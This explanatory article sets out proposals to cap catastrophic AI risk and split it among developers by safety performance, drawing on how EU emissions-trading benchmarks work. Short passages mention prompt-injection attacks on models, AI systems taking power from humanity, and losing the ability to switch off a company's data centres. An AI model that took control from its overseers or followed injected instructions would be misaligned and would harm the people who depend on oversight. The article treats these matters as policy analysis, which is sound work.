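# Performance-Earned Risk Allowances for AI Developers

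## Risk budgets, allowances and the idea of earning a share

A performance-earned risk allowance is a proposed way to regulate companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. A public authority would set a limit on the total catastrophic risk from AI development, divide that amount among developers, and give larger shares to those with stronger evidence that their systems are safe. The idea draws on climate policy, where the European Union allocates some emission permits according to how cleanly the best factories make a product. No government divides AI risk this way, but parts of the approach exist separately in aviation rules, proposals to slow AI development, and AI companies' published safety policies.

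### From a tolerance to a budget

Safety engineers describe a risk by the probability and severity of a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from an international guide for writing safety standards and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A risk counts as catastrophic when the severity is extreme, meaning mass deaths, economic damage on a national scale, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Companies differ on how severe a harm must be to meet this threshold.

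A risk tolerance is the level of risk that society will accept. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numerical probability for a described scenario, such as at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and they cite aviation as an example. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

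A risk budget is the amount of risk tolerated from a group of developers over a period, and a risk allowance is one developer's share of it. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.6 per cent chance each year that AI development as a whole causes an accident that kills 10,000 people. The budget is then 60 expected deaths a year. Three developers with equal allowances could each create a 0.2 per cent chance of the accident, or 20 expected deaths a year.

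Campos and colleagues use "budget" more narrowly, to mean the risk tolerance of a single developer. In their scheme, the developer can divide a fixed quantity of risk among the capabilities it builds. For example, better coding ability makes AI-enabled cyberattacks more likely, so a company that wants to lead in coding would assign more of its budget to cyber misuse and less to other risks.

Campos and colleagues translate the budget into pairs of measurable thresholds for daily use. A *key risk indicator* tracks danger, usually through a capability score, and a *key control indicator* tracks how well the safeguards work. In their invented example, once a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the company must protect it at a specified security level, because only then does the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage stay below 1 per cent. Fixing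 any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards determines the third. If the company cannot reach the required safeguard level, it must stop development until it can. Since few safeguards work against the gravest risks, they expect developers to adjust capability in practice. Better safeguards would therefore allow more capability under the same tolerance, and every scheme for earning a share depends on this relationship. They concede that such numerical links are still difficult to establish.

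The same accounting works at other scales. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating risk continuously, sets separate maximum risks for the datasets, hardware and models in one AI system and adds them up. Doing the same for companies instead of components would give a risk budget for an industry.

### One budget, several developers

A manager who sees that cyber risk is high can reduce other risks within the company, but nobody has that authority across companies, and each has an incentive to take too much risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a race in which a laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories during a "takeoff period" in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. The period lasts 18 months when the laboratories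 race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. The model is illustrative, so its finding that the rule lengthens the period is more reliable than the size of the difference.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, comes closest to a worked-out risk budget for several developers. Among other options, it proposes that each frontier company may create at most about 1 per cent existential risk per month, as judged by independent assessors with employee-level access. Existential risk here mainly means AI systems permanently taking power from humanity. The group starts from the total risk, supposing that an unregulated takeoff would carry a 75 per cent chance of takeover and that regulation could lower this to around 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. It then splits the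 remaining risk among three companies.

The monthly figure depends a lot on the length of the period. A 40 per cent total spread over 18 months allows each of three companies about 0.95 per cent a month, while over 30 months it allows less than 0.6 per cent. Small monthly risks also add up faster than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). One company at 1 per cent a month reaches about 11 per cent in a year. Three companies at that rate reach about 30 per cent if their risks are independent.

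The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high" compared with the aviation standard, but defends it as possibly the best that one country can achieve alone. A budget set this way reflects what a regulator thinks it can achieve, so it isn't evidence that the public has agreed to the risk.

### Four ways to divide it

A regulator with a fixed total has four main ways to hand it out.

- **Past use:** each developer receives allowances in proportion to what it did before, which protects existing firms and rewards those that took the most risk early.
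- **Equal shares:** each developer receives the same amount, as under the AI Futures Project's monthly cap.
- **Auction:** developers bid, and the room goes to whoever pays most.
- **Performance:** a developer's room depends on how little risk it creates for what it does.

Some AI proposals already include auctions, but for machines rather than risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario in which governments cap the total production of robots and computing power and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable "AI Allowances" for computation, mainly to encourage efficiency. Unless the regulator weights the permits by risk, a careful developer and a reckless one need the same permits for the same amount of computing power. The second paper also explains why the cap matters. In an emissions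 credit programme, firms earn credits against a baseline but nothing limits the total, so emissions can rise as the economy grows. A scheme that rewarded safe developers without first fixing a risk budget would likewise leave total risk unlimited.

The case for basing allowances on performance rests on two claims. The first is that it rewards safety work, because a developer that lowers its risk is allowed to do more. The AI Futures Project gives examples of what companies might then choose, such as algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, expensive monitoring of AI systems inside the company, and a named person with the power to withdraw a misbehaving model. Its argument concerns an equal cap, which also rewards safety because a safer company can advance further before reaching the limit.

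The other claim is about getting more from the same budget. Suppose the three developers from before differ in risk intensity, which is the risk per unit of output. Output here means the amount of AI activity under regulation. All the risks below are chances per year.

| Developer | Risk per unit of output | Equal allowance | Output | Allowance by performance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.2% | 20 | 0.3% | 30 |
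| B | 0.02% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.2% | 10 |
| C | 0.04% | 0.2% | 5 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Total | | 0.6% | 35 | 0.6% | 42.5 |

Society bears the same risk in both cases and gets about a fifth more activity when the safer developer holds more of the budget. The table shows a *merit-share rule*, under which a developer's share of the budget grows with its measured safety. The milder alternative is a *uniform benchmark rule*, under which every developer receives the same allowance per unit of output, and one that needs less can use the difference to increase its output.

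The arithmetic supports performance-based allowances less strongly than it seems to. Taken to its conclusion, it would give developer A the whole budget, which would yield 60 units of output and create a monopoly. It also assumes that A's risk per unit stays constant as A expands. An auction might produce a similar allocation without anyone ranking the developers, since A gets more output from each allowance and can afford to bid more for it. But that works only if the developers value a unit of output about equally. A rich developer in a hurry could outbid a safe one, which is probably the best reason to allocate by performance rather than price.

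The strength of the incentive depends on how much a developer's effort can improve safety. In Gan's scenario for a risk ceiling, the final model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months if the company devotes all of its computing power to it, and twice as long if the research is half as productive. Nobody has measured how much research it takes to halve the hazard, and a regulator would have to write the rule before finding out.

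The AI Futures Project acknowledges other weaknesses. Companies will put pressure on the assessors. A government could use a risk score to punish a firm it dislikes, and nobody could prove the judgement was biased, whereas a limit on computing power applies equally to every company and is easier to check. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to do long-term research. The first two problems are more serious under a merit-share rule than under an equal cap, because every difference in the scores changes some company's allowance. Under an equal cap, an assessor's error matters mostly for companies close to the limit.

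### What counts as evidence of safety

All of this assumes that developers can show how safe they are. There are several kinds of safety evidence, and producing it and having others check it is called assurance.

*Capability tests* measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a protected network. A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. *Safeguard tests* measure whether the protections hold. Some test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what a model reads. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update on risk management with advisers from 30 countries, collects developers' own figures for these attacks. Success rates have fallen somewhat, but attackers with ten attempts still succeed about half the time.

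*Audits* bring in people who do not answer to the team under review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined risks at several companies with their consent, but the AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report contains no numerical estimates, which a risk cap would need. *Incident records* show what went wrong in use. They are of limited use where one failure would be irreversible, because a company's record can be clean until its first catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues add that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

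A *safety case* combines the other kinds into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. For AI, the argument is usually that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that the controls around the model would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Several leading developers now mention safety cases in their policies, though specialists still dispute how well the method suits general-purpose AI.

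### How far practice is from a budget

Since 2023, AI companies have published "frontier safety frameworks", policies on how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that these frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, and in what the companies promise to do at each. These differences alone would make it hard to add the companies' risks together.

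SaferAI, the organisation behind the Campos framework, has examined risk tolerances most closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 per cent and xAI 13 per cent. Almost all the others scored below 10 per cent.

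Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, but sets no tolerance for loss of control. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining the terms. No company says what probability of these outcomes it would accept, and without probabilities the risks cannot be added up or divided into shares. OpenAI's definition, for example, is compatible with a yearly risk of either one in a million or one in ten. The companies also don't document how they arrived at their tolerances.

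Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses letting them judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic's rationale was that if a rival had already released something equally dangerous without protection, Anthropic would add little to the risk. Each company could truthfully make this argument while the total risk kept growing, which a shared budget is meant to prevent.

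These scores measure documents, so they don't show whether a company does better in private than on paper or breaks its promises. SaferAI also marked the frameworks against its own demanding standard, and it assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, made a broader assessment, grading nine companies on six areas of safety. The best grade was Anthropic's C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had promised to stop development, as the Korean journalist 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*.

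So far, the law has regulated developers through documents they write themselves. Stelling and colleagues describe two regimes of this kind. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A developer whose framework sets no numerical risk tolerance therefore can't be fined under this provision for exceeding one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but, as Gan observes, does not limit speed.

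Numerical triggers are still only proposals. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasting systems read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster up to a year ahead, and these forecasts would trigger regulation before tests or accidents had revealed the danger.

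## How the EU Emissions Trading System sets and applies product benchmarks

The EU has a numerical limit on greenhouse gases from industry and a formula for dividing it, neither of which exists for AI risk. The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) started in 2005 and covers about 10,000 industrial facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Ireland Floats EU Carbon Reform Tweaks to Advance Divisive Talks*. Each facility must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the total number of allowances shrinks over time. Governments auction about 57 per cent of the allowances and give most of the rest for free to industries that might otherwise move production to countries with weaker climate rules, a problem called carbon leakage.

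Benchmarks determine how many free allowances a facility gets. The system has 52 product benchmarks, for goods such as cement clinker, ammonia and newsprint, according to López Hernández's briefing for the European Parliament, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*. Two "fallback" benchmarks, for heat and fuel, apply where a product has no benchmark of its own.

### From plant data to a benchmark

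A benchmark applies to a *sub-installation*, the part of a facility that makes one benchmarked product. A steelworks may contain several. Operators report the output and emissions of each, outside verifiers check the reports, and national governments send them to the European Commission, the EU's executive. For each product, the Commission ranks the sub-installations by emissions per tonne of product and averages the cleanest 10 per cent.

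The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026), which contains the values for 2026–2030, describes how the Commission turns that average into a benchmark. The Commission compares the average for 2021–22 with a starting value for 2007–08 and works out how much it fell per year over those 14 years. It then assumes that the value keeps falling at the same rate until 2027–28, 20 years after the start and near the middle of the period in which the benchmark applies. The law limits the rate to between 0.3 and 2.5 per cent of the starting value per year, so the total cut over the 20 years is between 6 and 50 per cent. Agence Europe reported that the minimum rate was 0.2 per cent until the previous reform.

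The yearly rate is *r* = (*S* − *A*) / (14 × *S*), where *S* is the starting value and *A* is the average of the best tenth. Once *r* is within the limits, the benchmark is *S* × (1 − 20*r*). Three products show how much the results can differ. The starting values come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/873* (2024), and all figures except the percentages are in tonnes of carbon dioxide, or allowances, per tonne of product.

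| Product | Starting value | Best tenth, 2021–22 | Cut over 20 years | Benchmark, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker | 0.766 | 0.689 | 14.4% | 0.656 |
| Tissue paper | 0.334 | 0.170 | 50% (the maximum) | 0.167 |
| Hot metal (iron for steelmaking) | 1.328 | 1.360 | 6% (the minimum) | 1.248 |

The clinker benchmark follows the formula. The best tissue mills improved so fast that the formula would have cut their benchmark by 70 per cent, but the upper limit held the cut to 50 per cent. The best ironworks emitted slightly more than the starting value, but the lower limit still reduced their benchmark by 6 per cent.

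Of the 52 product benchmarks, 35 are below the average of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants and 17 are above it, although people often describe a benchmark as that average. The lower values are mostly due to the formula, which assumes progress that had not yet happened in 2022. A clinker plant that matched the cleanest 10 per cent in 2021–22 and then did not improve would have to buy allowances for about 5 per cent of its emissions, even though López Hernández writes that this group, and only this group, receives its full allocation free. The newsprint benchmark, by contrast, is about eight times the average of the cleanest 10 per cent, so the cleanest mills receive far more allowances than they need.

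### From a benchmark to a plant's allowances

A plant's free allocation is a multiplication:

free allowances = benchmark × activity level × exposure factor × border factor × correction factor

The *activity level* is the plant's median yearly output over a baseline period, which is 2019–2023 for the current allocation. The Commission uses the median so that one unusual year, such as a recession year, has little influence.

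The *exposure factor* is 1 for sectors the EU lists as being at high risk of carbon leakage. For less exposed sectors, it is 0.3 and falls to zero by 2030.

The *border factor* applies to goods such as steel, cement and aluminium, whose importers are starting to pay a carbon price under the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. As that charge phases in, free allowances for European producers of the same goods phase out. The factor falls from 97.5 per cent in 2026 to 51.5 per cent in 2030, and under current law free allocation for these goods ends in 2034.

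The *correction factor* shrinks every plant's allocation when the total would exceed the limit.

If two plants each make 100,000 tonnes a year of a product with a benchmark of 1.5, and the last three factors are all 1, each plant receives 150,000 free allowances. The first plant emits 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, or 140,000 tonnes in total, so it can sell 10,000 allowances. The second emits 2.0 tonnes per tonne of product, or 200,000 in total, so it must buy 50,000. The Commission valued 88 million allowances at about €6 billion in 2026, or roughly €68 each, according to The Brussels Times' *EU backs €6b savings for energy sector, but at emissions cost*. At that price, the cleaner plant earns about €0.7 million a year and the dirtier one pays about €3.4 million.

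Both plants receive 1.5 allowances per tonne of product, even though the first is cleaner. These allowances cover 107 per cent of the first plant's emissions and 75 per cent of the second's. The EU system therefore follows what the previous section called a uniform benchmark rule. A proposal that gives safer AI developers a bigger share of the budget goes further than the EU system on which it is modelled.

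Either plant saves one allowance for each tonne it avoids, because its free allocation does not depend on its own emissions (except slightly, through later benchmark updates, if it belongs to the best tenth). A plant that had to buy every allowance at auction would save the same amount, so the incentive to cut emissions does not come from the benchmark. The benchmark changes who bears the cost. If the EU instead handed out allowances in proportion to past emissions, the dirtier plant would receive more than the cleaner one, and an operator that cleaned up its plant would expect to lose allowances later.

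Output affects the allocation, so free allowances partly subsidise production. Until 2021, the EU adjusted a plant's allocation only after a significant change in its capacity. It now does so when the plant's average output over two years differs by 15 per cent or more from the level used in the original calculation. If the plants in the example increased output to 110,000 tonnes, they would still receive 150,000 allowances and would have to cover the extra emissions themselves. At 120,000 tonnes, they would qualify for more allowances.

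### The correction factor

Governments calculate free allocations plant by plant, while the total available is set for the system as a whole. The benchmarks don't ensure that the plants' allocations add up to that total. If they exceed it, the correction factor reduces them all by the same proportion, which protects the share of allowances reserved for auction.

The factor fell each year, from 94.27 per cent in 2013 to 78.01 per cent in 2020. A court ruling forced the EU to revise it in 2017. Over those eight years, the factor reduced industry's free allowances by an average of nearly 14 per cent. At the 2020 level, both plants in the example would receive 117,015 allowances. The cleaner plant would have to buy 22,985 allowances instead of selling 10,000, even though it beats the benchmark.

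For 2021–2025 the factor was 100 per cent, meaning no reduction. A 2018 reform also created a reserve, equal to 3 per cent of all allowances, that the EU can release to avoid a reduction. Reductions could return as the overall limit tightens. An industry statement in SteelOrbis' *European energy-intensive industries seek stronger carbon leakage protection under EU ETS* cites a Commission estimate that the factor could remove up to 70 per cent of free allocation by 2040.

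### Rules that depend on a plant's own performance

Two provisions do treat plants differently according to how clean they are. The first exempts the best performers from the correction factor. A sub-installation qualifies only if its emissions per tonne were below the *average* of the cleanest 10 per cent under its benchmark in 2021–22. López Hernández describes the exemption as covering the 10 per cent most efficient installations, but part of that group does not beat the average and so fails the test. The whole facility is exempt if its qualifying sub-installations account for more than 60 per cent of its preliminary free allocation.

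This creates an abrupt threshold. A facility at 61 per cent keeps its full allocation, including the part for its dirtier processes, while one at 59 per cent takes the reduction on everything. The Commission must account for the exemption when it calculates the factor, so it has to cut other plants' allocations further to stay within the same total.

Under the second provision, a facility loses 20 per cent of its free allowances if at least one of its product sub-installations was above the 80th percentile for emissions per tonne. Sub-installations that account for 20 per cent or less of the facility's allocation don't trigger the rule. A facility can avoid the cut by submitting a *climate neutrality plan*, which sets out how it will eliminate its net emissions. The national authority must approve the plan's content and format, and a verifier must confirm that the facility has met its interim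 targets.

The table applies these provisions to the two plants, assuming that the cleaner one qualifies for the exemption. It omits the slightly larger reduction that the exemption would cause for other plants.

| Case | Plant at 1.4 | Plant at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | receives 150,000, sells 10,000 | receives 150,000, buys 50,000 |
| Correction factor of 78.01%, no exemption | receives 117,015, buys 22,985 | receives 117,015, buys 82,985 |
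| Same factor, cleaner plant exempt | receives 150,000, sells 10,000 | receives 117,015, buys 82,985 |
| No correction factor, dirtier plant has no plan | receives 150,000, sells 10,000 | receives 120,000, buys 80,000 |

In the last two cases, the cleaner plant receives more allowances per tonne of product. The exemption has had no effect so far because it was introduced after the years in which the correction factor reduced allocations. The penalty for the dirtiest plants is in effect, but it uses the ranking from 2016 and 2017, so a plant that modernised in 2019 still needs a plan to keep its full allocation in 2026.

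Under a separate condition, facilities that must undergo energy audits lose 20 per cent of their free allowances if they do not carry out the auditors' recommendations. Several exceptions apply, such as when an investment would take more than three years to pay for itself. A facility that fails both conditions still loses only 20 per cent. A facility can recover allowances lost over an audit once a verifier confirms that it has carried out the recommendations.

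### Benchmarks that reward energy use

The fallback benchmarks have no product to count, so a plant's "activity" is its energy consumption. The heat benchmark gives 31.2 allowances per terajoule of measurable heat, such as steam. The fuel benchmark gives 28.1 per terajoule of energy used for heat that the plant cannot meter this way, as in many furnaces.

The climate NGO Sandbag objects that this encourages waste, and a short calculation supports the objection. Natural gas emits 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. A factory that burns 1,000 terajoules emits 56,100 tonnes, receives 28,100 free allowances and buys 28,000. If it makes the same goods with 800 terajoules, its emissions fall by 11,220 tonnes, but it also loses 5,620 free allowances once the lower consumption enters the baseline. It therefore buys only 5,600 fewer allowances, about half the reduction it would get under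 a product benchmark.

The distortion affects energy saving more than the choice of fuel. If the factory got the same 1,000 terajoules from biomass, which the EU counts as free of emissions, it would keep its whole allocation. According to Sandbag, plants that did this drove down the average emissions of the best tenth of plants. For heat, that average is 7.2 tonnes per terajoule, less than a quarter of the benchmark, which would have fallen further without the 50 per cent limit on cuts.

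Sandbag wants the Commission to replace the fallback benchmarks with product benchmarks, set per tonne of sugar or refractory ceramics, for example. It argues that the only extra information needed is production data for 2021 and 2022. The Commission had suggested separate heat and fuel benchmarks for each sector, which would still have been based on energy use rather than output.

Some emissions, such as those from certain chemical processes, do not fit even the heat and fuel benchmarks. For these, the EU gives a plant allowances equal to 97 per cent of its historical emissions, falling to 91 per cent from 2028. This allocation does not depend on performance, so the EU system is performance-based only where it has a suitable measure of output.

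### The 2026–2030 update and its politics

The latest update, based on the 2021–22 data, reduced free allocation by more than 16 per cent on average in 2026 compared with 2021. Heat and fuel had some of the largest cuts, at 34 per cent each. The European Commission's *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* (2026) estimates that industry will still get free allowances for about 75 per cent of its emissions.

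Some benchmarks rose because of how the Commission treated electricity. For 14 products, including steel from electric arc furnaces, the old benchmark values included emissions from generating the electricity, but plants received allowances only for what they emitted directly. A reform in 2024 removed that restriction so that factories would not lose allowances by switching from fuel to electricity. The Commission then kept the electricity emissions in the new values, which adds about €4 billion in free allowances over five years. Sandbag calls this a windfall, since it nearly triples the free allocation of electric arc furnaces, while the Commission calls it an incentive to electrify. Both descriptions are plausible, because the extra allowances give companies a stronger reason to build new electric furnaces but also go to companies that built theirs years ago.

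Lobbying began well before the Commission published its draft. In February 2026, energy-intensive industries asked it to suspend further benchmark cuts. Italy wanted to freeze the old values, and Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania later made the same request. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain objected to the heat and fuel benchmarks. A four-week consultation drew more than 400 replies, over half from companies and 38 per cent from business associations.

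On 15 June, 17 member states voted for the benchmark update, five voted against and five abstained. *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026) reports that the Commission won the vote by promising to review its method and provide more free allowances.

The European Commission kept the second promise in July. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) raises the heat and fuel benchmarks by working backwards from the number of unused allowances. Around 80 million allowances remained before the correction factor would start to reduce allocations, and the proposal lowers the maximum yearly cut for heat and fuel to whatever rate uses up all of them. The Commission had considered separate benchmarks for each sector, but found that these would not increase free allocation enough. Oil and gas companies stay on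 the stricter rate. For everyone else on the fallback benchmarks, the number of unused allowances now determines the result in practice, rather than the best performers' emissions.

Governments and Parliament agreed on a larger version on 12 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. It provides about 121 million allowances: 88 million already available, 5 million reserved for highly exposed sectors, and 28 million that the EU had withheld from facilities that missed conditions such as energy audits and climate neutrality plans. At €68 each, those 28 million are worth about €1.9 billion. The EU had imposed real penalties for poor performance, but it will now give the withheld allowances to industry for free.

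### Effects on emissions and investment

It is hard to tell whether benchmarking changed what companies do. In 2025, emissions covered by the ETS were less than half their 2005 level, but that total includes power stations, most of which get no free allowances. The fall also reflects the carbon price, which would exist even without benchmarks.

The benchmark data are more direct evidence of whether benchmarks reduce emissions, but they are inconclusive. Between 2007–08 and 2021–22, emissions per tonne at the best tenth of clinker plants fell by 10 per cent, while the equivalent figure for hot metal rose slightly. Both products had the same allocation method, so differences in technology probably mattered more. The data also cover only the best-performing plants, and some figures changed because the benchmark definitions changed. The figure for processed iron ore fell from 0.171 to 0.024 after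 the Commission opened that benchmark to alternative products. The rules apply to every eligible plant in the EU, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar European plants without a benchmark.

There is better evidence that a benchmark's boundaries affect which investments are profitable. Direct reduction, a cleaner way to make iron, emits about 0.39 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of iron in the EU, according to Sandbag. Since the 2024 reform it has belonged to the hot metal benchmark, so a producer receives 1.248 allowances per tonne of iron and has 0.858 left over, worth about €58. The law also keeps these plants out of the current average, so they do not lower the benchmark for blast furnaces. A steelmaker that melts scrap in an electric furnace gets only 0.142 allowances per tonne, because its steel counts as a different product. The rules therefore reward replacing a blast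 furnace with direct reduction much more than replacing it with scrap melting. These figures describe incentives and do not show that anyone built a plant because of them.

Carbon Market Watch, an NGO, argues that free allowances weaken the incentive to invest in zero-carbon production. Industry groups reply that companies need the allowances to stay competitive and afford new equipment. The Commission seems to doubt that benchmarks alone bring enough investment, since its latest reform would make free allowances conditional on investing.

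### The revision under negotiation

The Commission proposed that wider reform of the ETS directive in July 2026, alongside the change to the fallback benchmarks. Companies that commit to investing in lower emissions could receive free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*. They would get 80 per cent of their allowances in yearly instalments once the authorities approved an investment plan, and the remaining 20 per cent after they completed the investment and a check confirmed significant emission cuts. Part of the allocation would therefore depend on what a company had achieved, regardless of its position relative to the benchmark.

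These conditions quickly became the main dispute among member states, according to a report from a ministers' meeting that month, *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026). Industry groups want no investment conditions. In November, Ireland, which chairs the negotiations between governments, offered a compromise that would release the last 20 per cent when construction begins, according to Rinnovabili's *Riforma del sistema ETS, più permessi di emissione gratuiti*. It would also exempt plants that had received fewer than 5,000 free allowances from submitting investment plans. A draft of 29 November raised the threshold for relief from the investment requirement to 20,000 a year, which would cover 30 per cent of companies, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները մինչև Սուրբ ծնունդ մոտենում են ածխածնային շուկայի վերափոխմանը* (2026), an Armenian report based on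 a Brussels newsletter.

Ireland's compromise would also base the benchmark on the average of the plants that make the cleanest 10 per cent of production, instead of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants, and update it every year instead of every five years. Industry groups complain that a few very efficient plants have too much influence under the current method. Suppose a sector has 100 plants, and the ten cleanest are small and make 2 per cent of its output. Today those ten set the average. Under the Irish text, the Commission would continue down the ranking until it reached 10 per cent of output, and the benchmark would be higher. If the cleanest plants were large, the change could lower the benchmark.

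By early December neither the member states nor Parliament had settled on a position. Sweden and the Netherlands want stricter rules, while Italy, Poland and Greece worry about the cost, and Bloomberg reports that both camps claim enough votes to block the other. Environment ministers meet on 11 December. In Parliament, the industry committee failed to agree on an opinion, and the environment committee votes on 7 December. RMF24's *W PE walka o każdy głos w sprawie ETS2* reports that Polish members want to delay the full Parliament's vote from mid-December to February, mainly because of a separate dispute over carbon prices for heating and transport fuel. The agreement on the fallback benchmarks still needs formal approval, and the programme it belongs to is due to be finished in the first quarter of 2027, according to EFE's *La UE acuerda aumentar en 120 millones los derechos gratuitos de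 emisión* (2026).

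## Turning emissions per tonne into risk per unit of AI activity

The EU formula works because everyone agrees on what a tonne of carbon dioxide or cement is. An AI version needs a unit of risk, a unit of output, and a reference intensity, meaning the risk per unit of output that counts as good performance. Nobody has settled any of these, and each choice favours some developers over others.

### The unit of risk

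A regulator could count either the probability of a particular catastrophe or the expected harm from all catastrophes. *CENTRY* uses expected harm, *R* = Σ *L*(*ω*) *p*(*ω*). For each possible outcome *ω*, the regulator multiplies the outcome's harm *L* by its probability *p* over a chosen period, then adds up the results. This puts a cyberattack and a pandemic on one scale, but someone has to assign a number to the harm from each.

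Using a probability avoids that valuation but requires a precise definition of the event. The AI Futures Project found this difficult for its monthly cap on existential risk, because an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before a late marker, such as a billion deaths, was reached. An early marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, leaves more time to act, but it is still somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on. A company's measured risk would also be higher under the early marker, because some incidents would reach it and go no further.

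Existing rules offer little help in calculating a risk intensity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds for risk, model capabilities and training compute, and notes that the EU AI Act's risk categories are not based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Capability and compute thresholds can trigger closer scrutiny, but they do not provide the figure for risk that a risk intensity needs.

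The regulator also has to decide what to measure risk against, and a benchmark scheme needs both a risk intensity and an allowance. The aviation standard is a risk intensity because it limits the risk per flight hour but not the number of hours. The AI Futures Project's cap limits a company's total monthly risk regardless of how much the company does, which makes it an allowance.

### The unit of output

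The EU mostly counts products that people want to buy. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the candidate units differ in which dangers they leave out.

**Training compute**, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the easiest to count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. But training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use the model, and a growing share of computing goes into running models instead of training them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using training compute to find models that need closer examination, and advises against using it alone to decide which safeguards they need.

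Compute is also a flawed measure of output because it is an input, a problem it shares with the EU's heat and fuel benchmarks. If a developer uses twice as many calculations to build an equally dangerous model, the risk per calculation halves and the developer looks safer. More efficient algorithms produce more capability per calculation, so measured risk per calculation can rise even though developers are no less careful.

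**Inference**, the computing used to run a model, is a closer measure of actual use. It is also large, and a regulator that counted only training would miss all of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that a typical exchange with a large model takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, its figure for OpenAI, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year, not far below the 10²⁷ that the largest training runs were approaching.

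A measure based on inference counts a request for a recipe the same as a request for help with a pathogen if both use the same amount of computing power. *Risk Tokens*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would address this kind of problem by classifying inference. Such a measure also combines sales to customers with a company's use of AI in its own research. The AI Futures Project considers the research use more dangerous, and one of its proposals would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers.

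The number of **users** indicates how far a model's effects could spread, but it can be misleading. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, imagines a research agent with only about 400 users, all inside one company, whose code feeds into systems that many others depend on. A measure based on the number of users would give that agent very little weight.

**Autonomous agent-hours**, the time that AI systems spend acting without step-by-step instructions, are the closest match to flight hours. They measure how long a system has to do damage while nobody is watching. But they leave out the risk from a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, and they count an hour with unrestricted internet access the same as an hour in a sealed test environment. They also don't account for faster models doing more in each hour.

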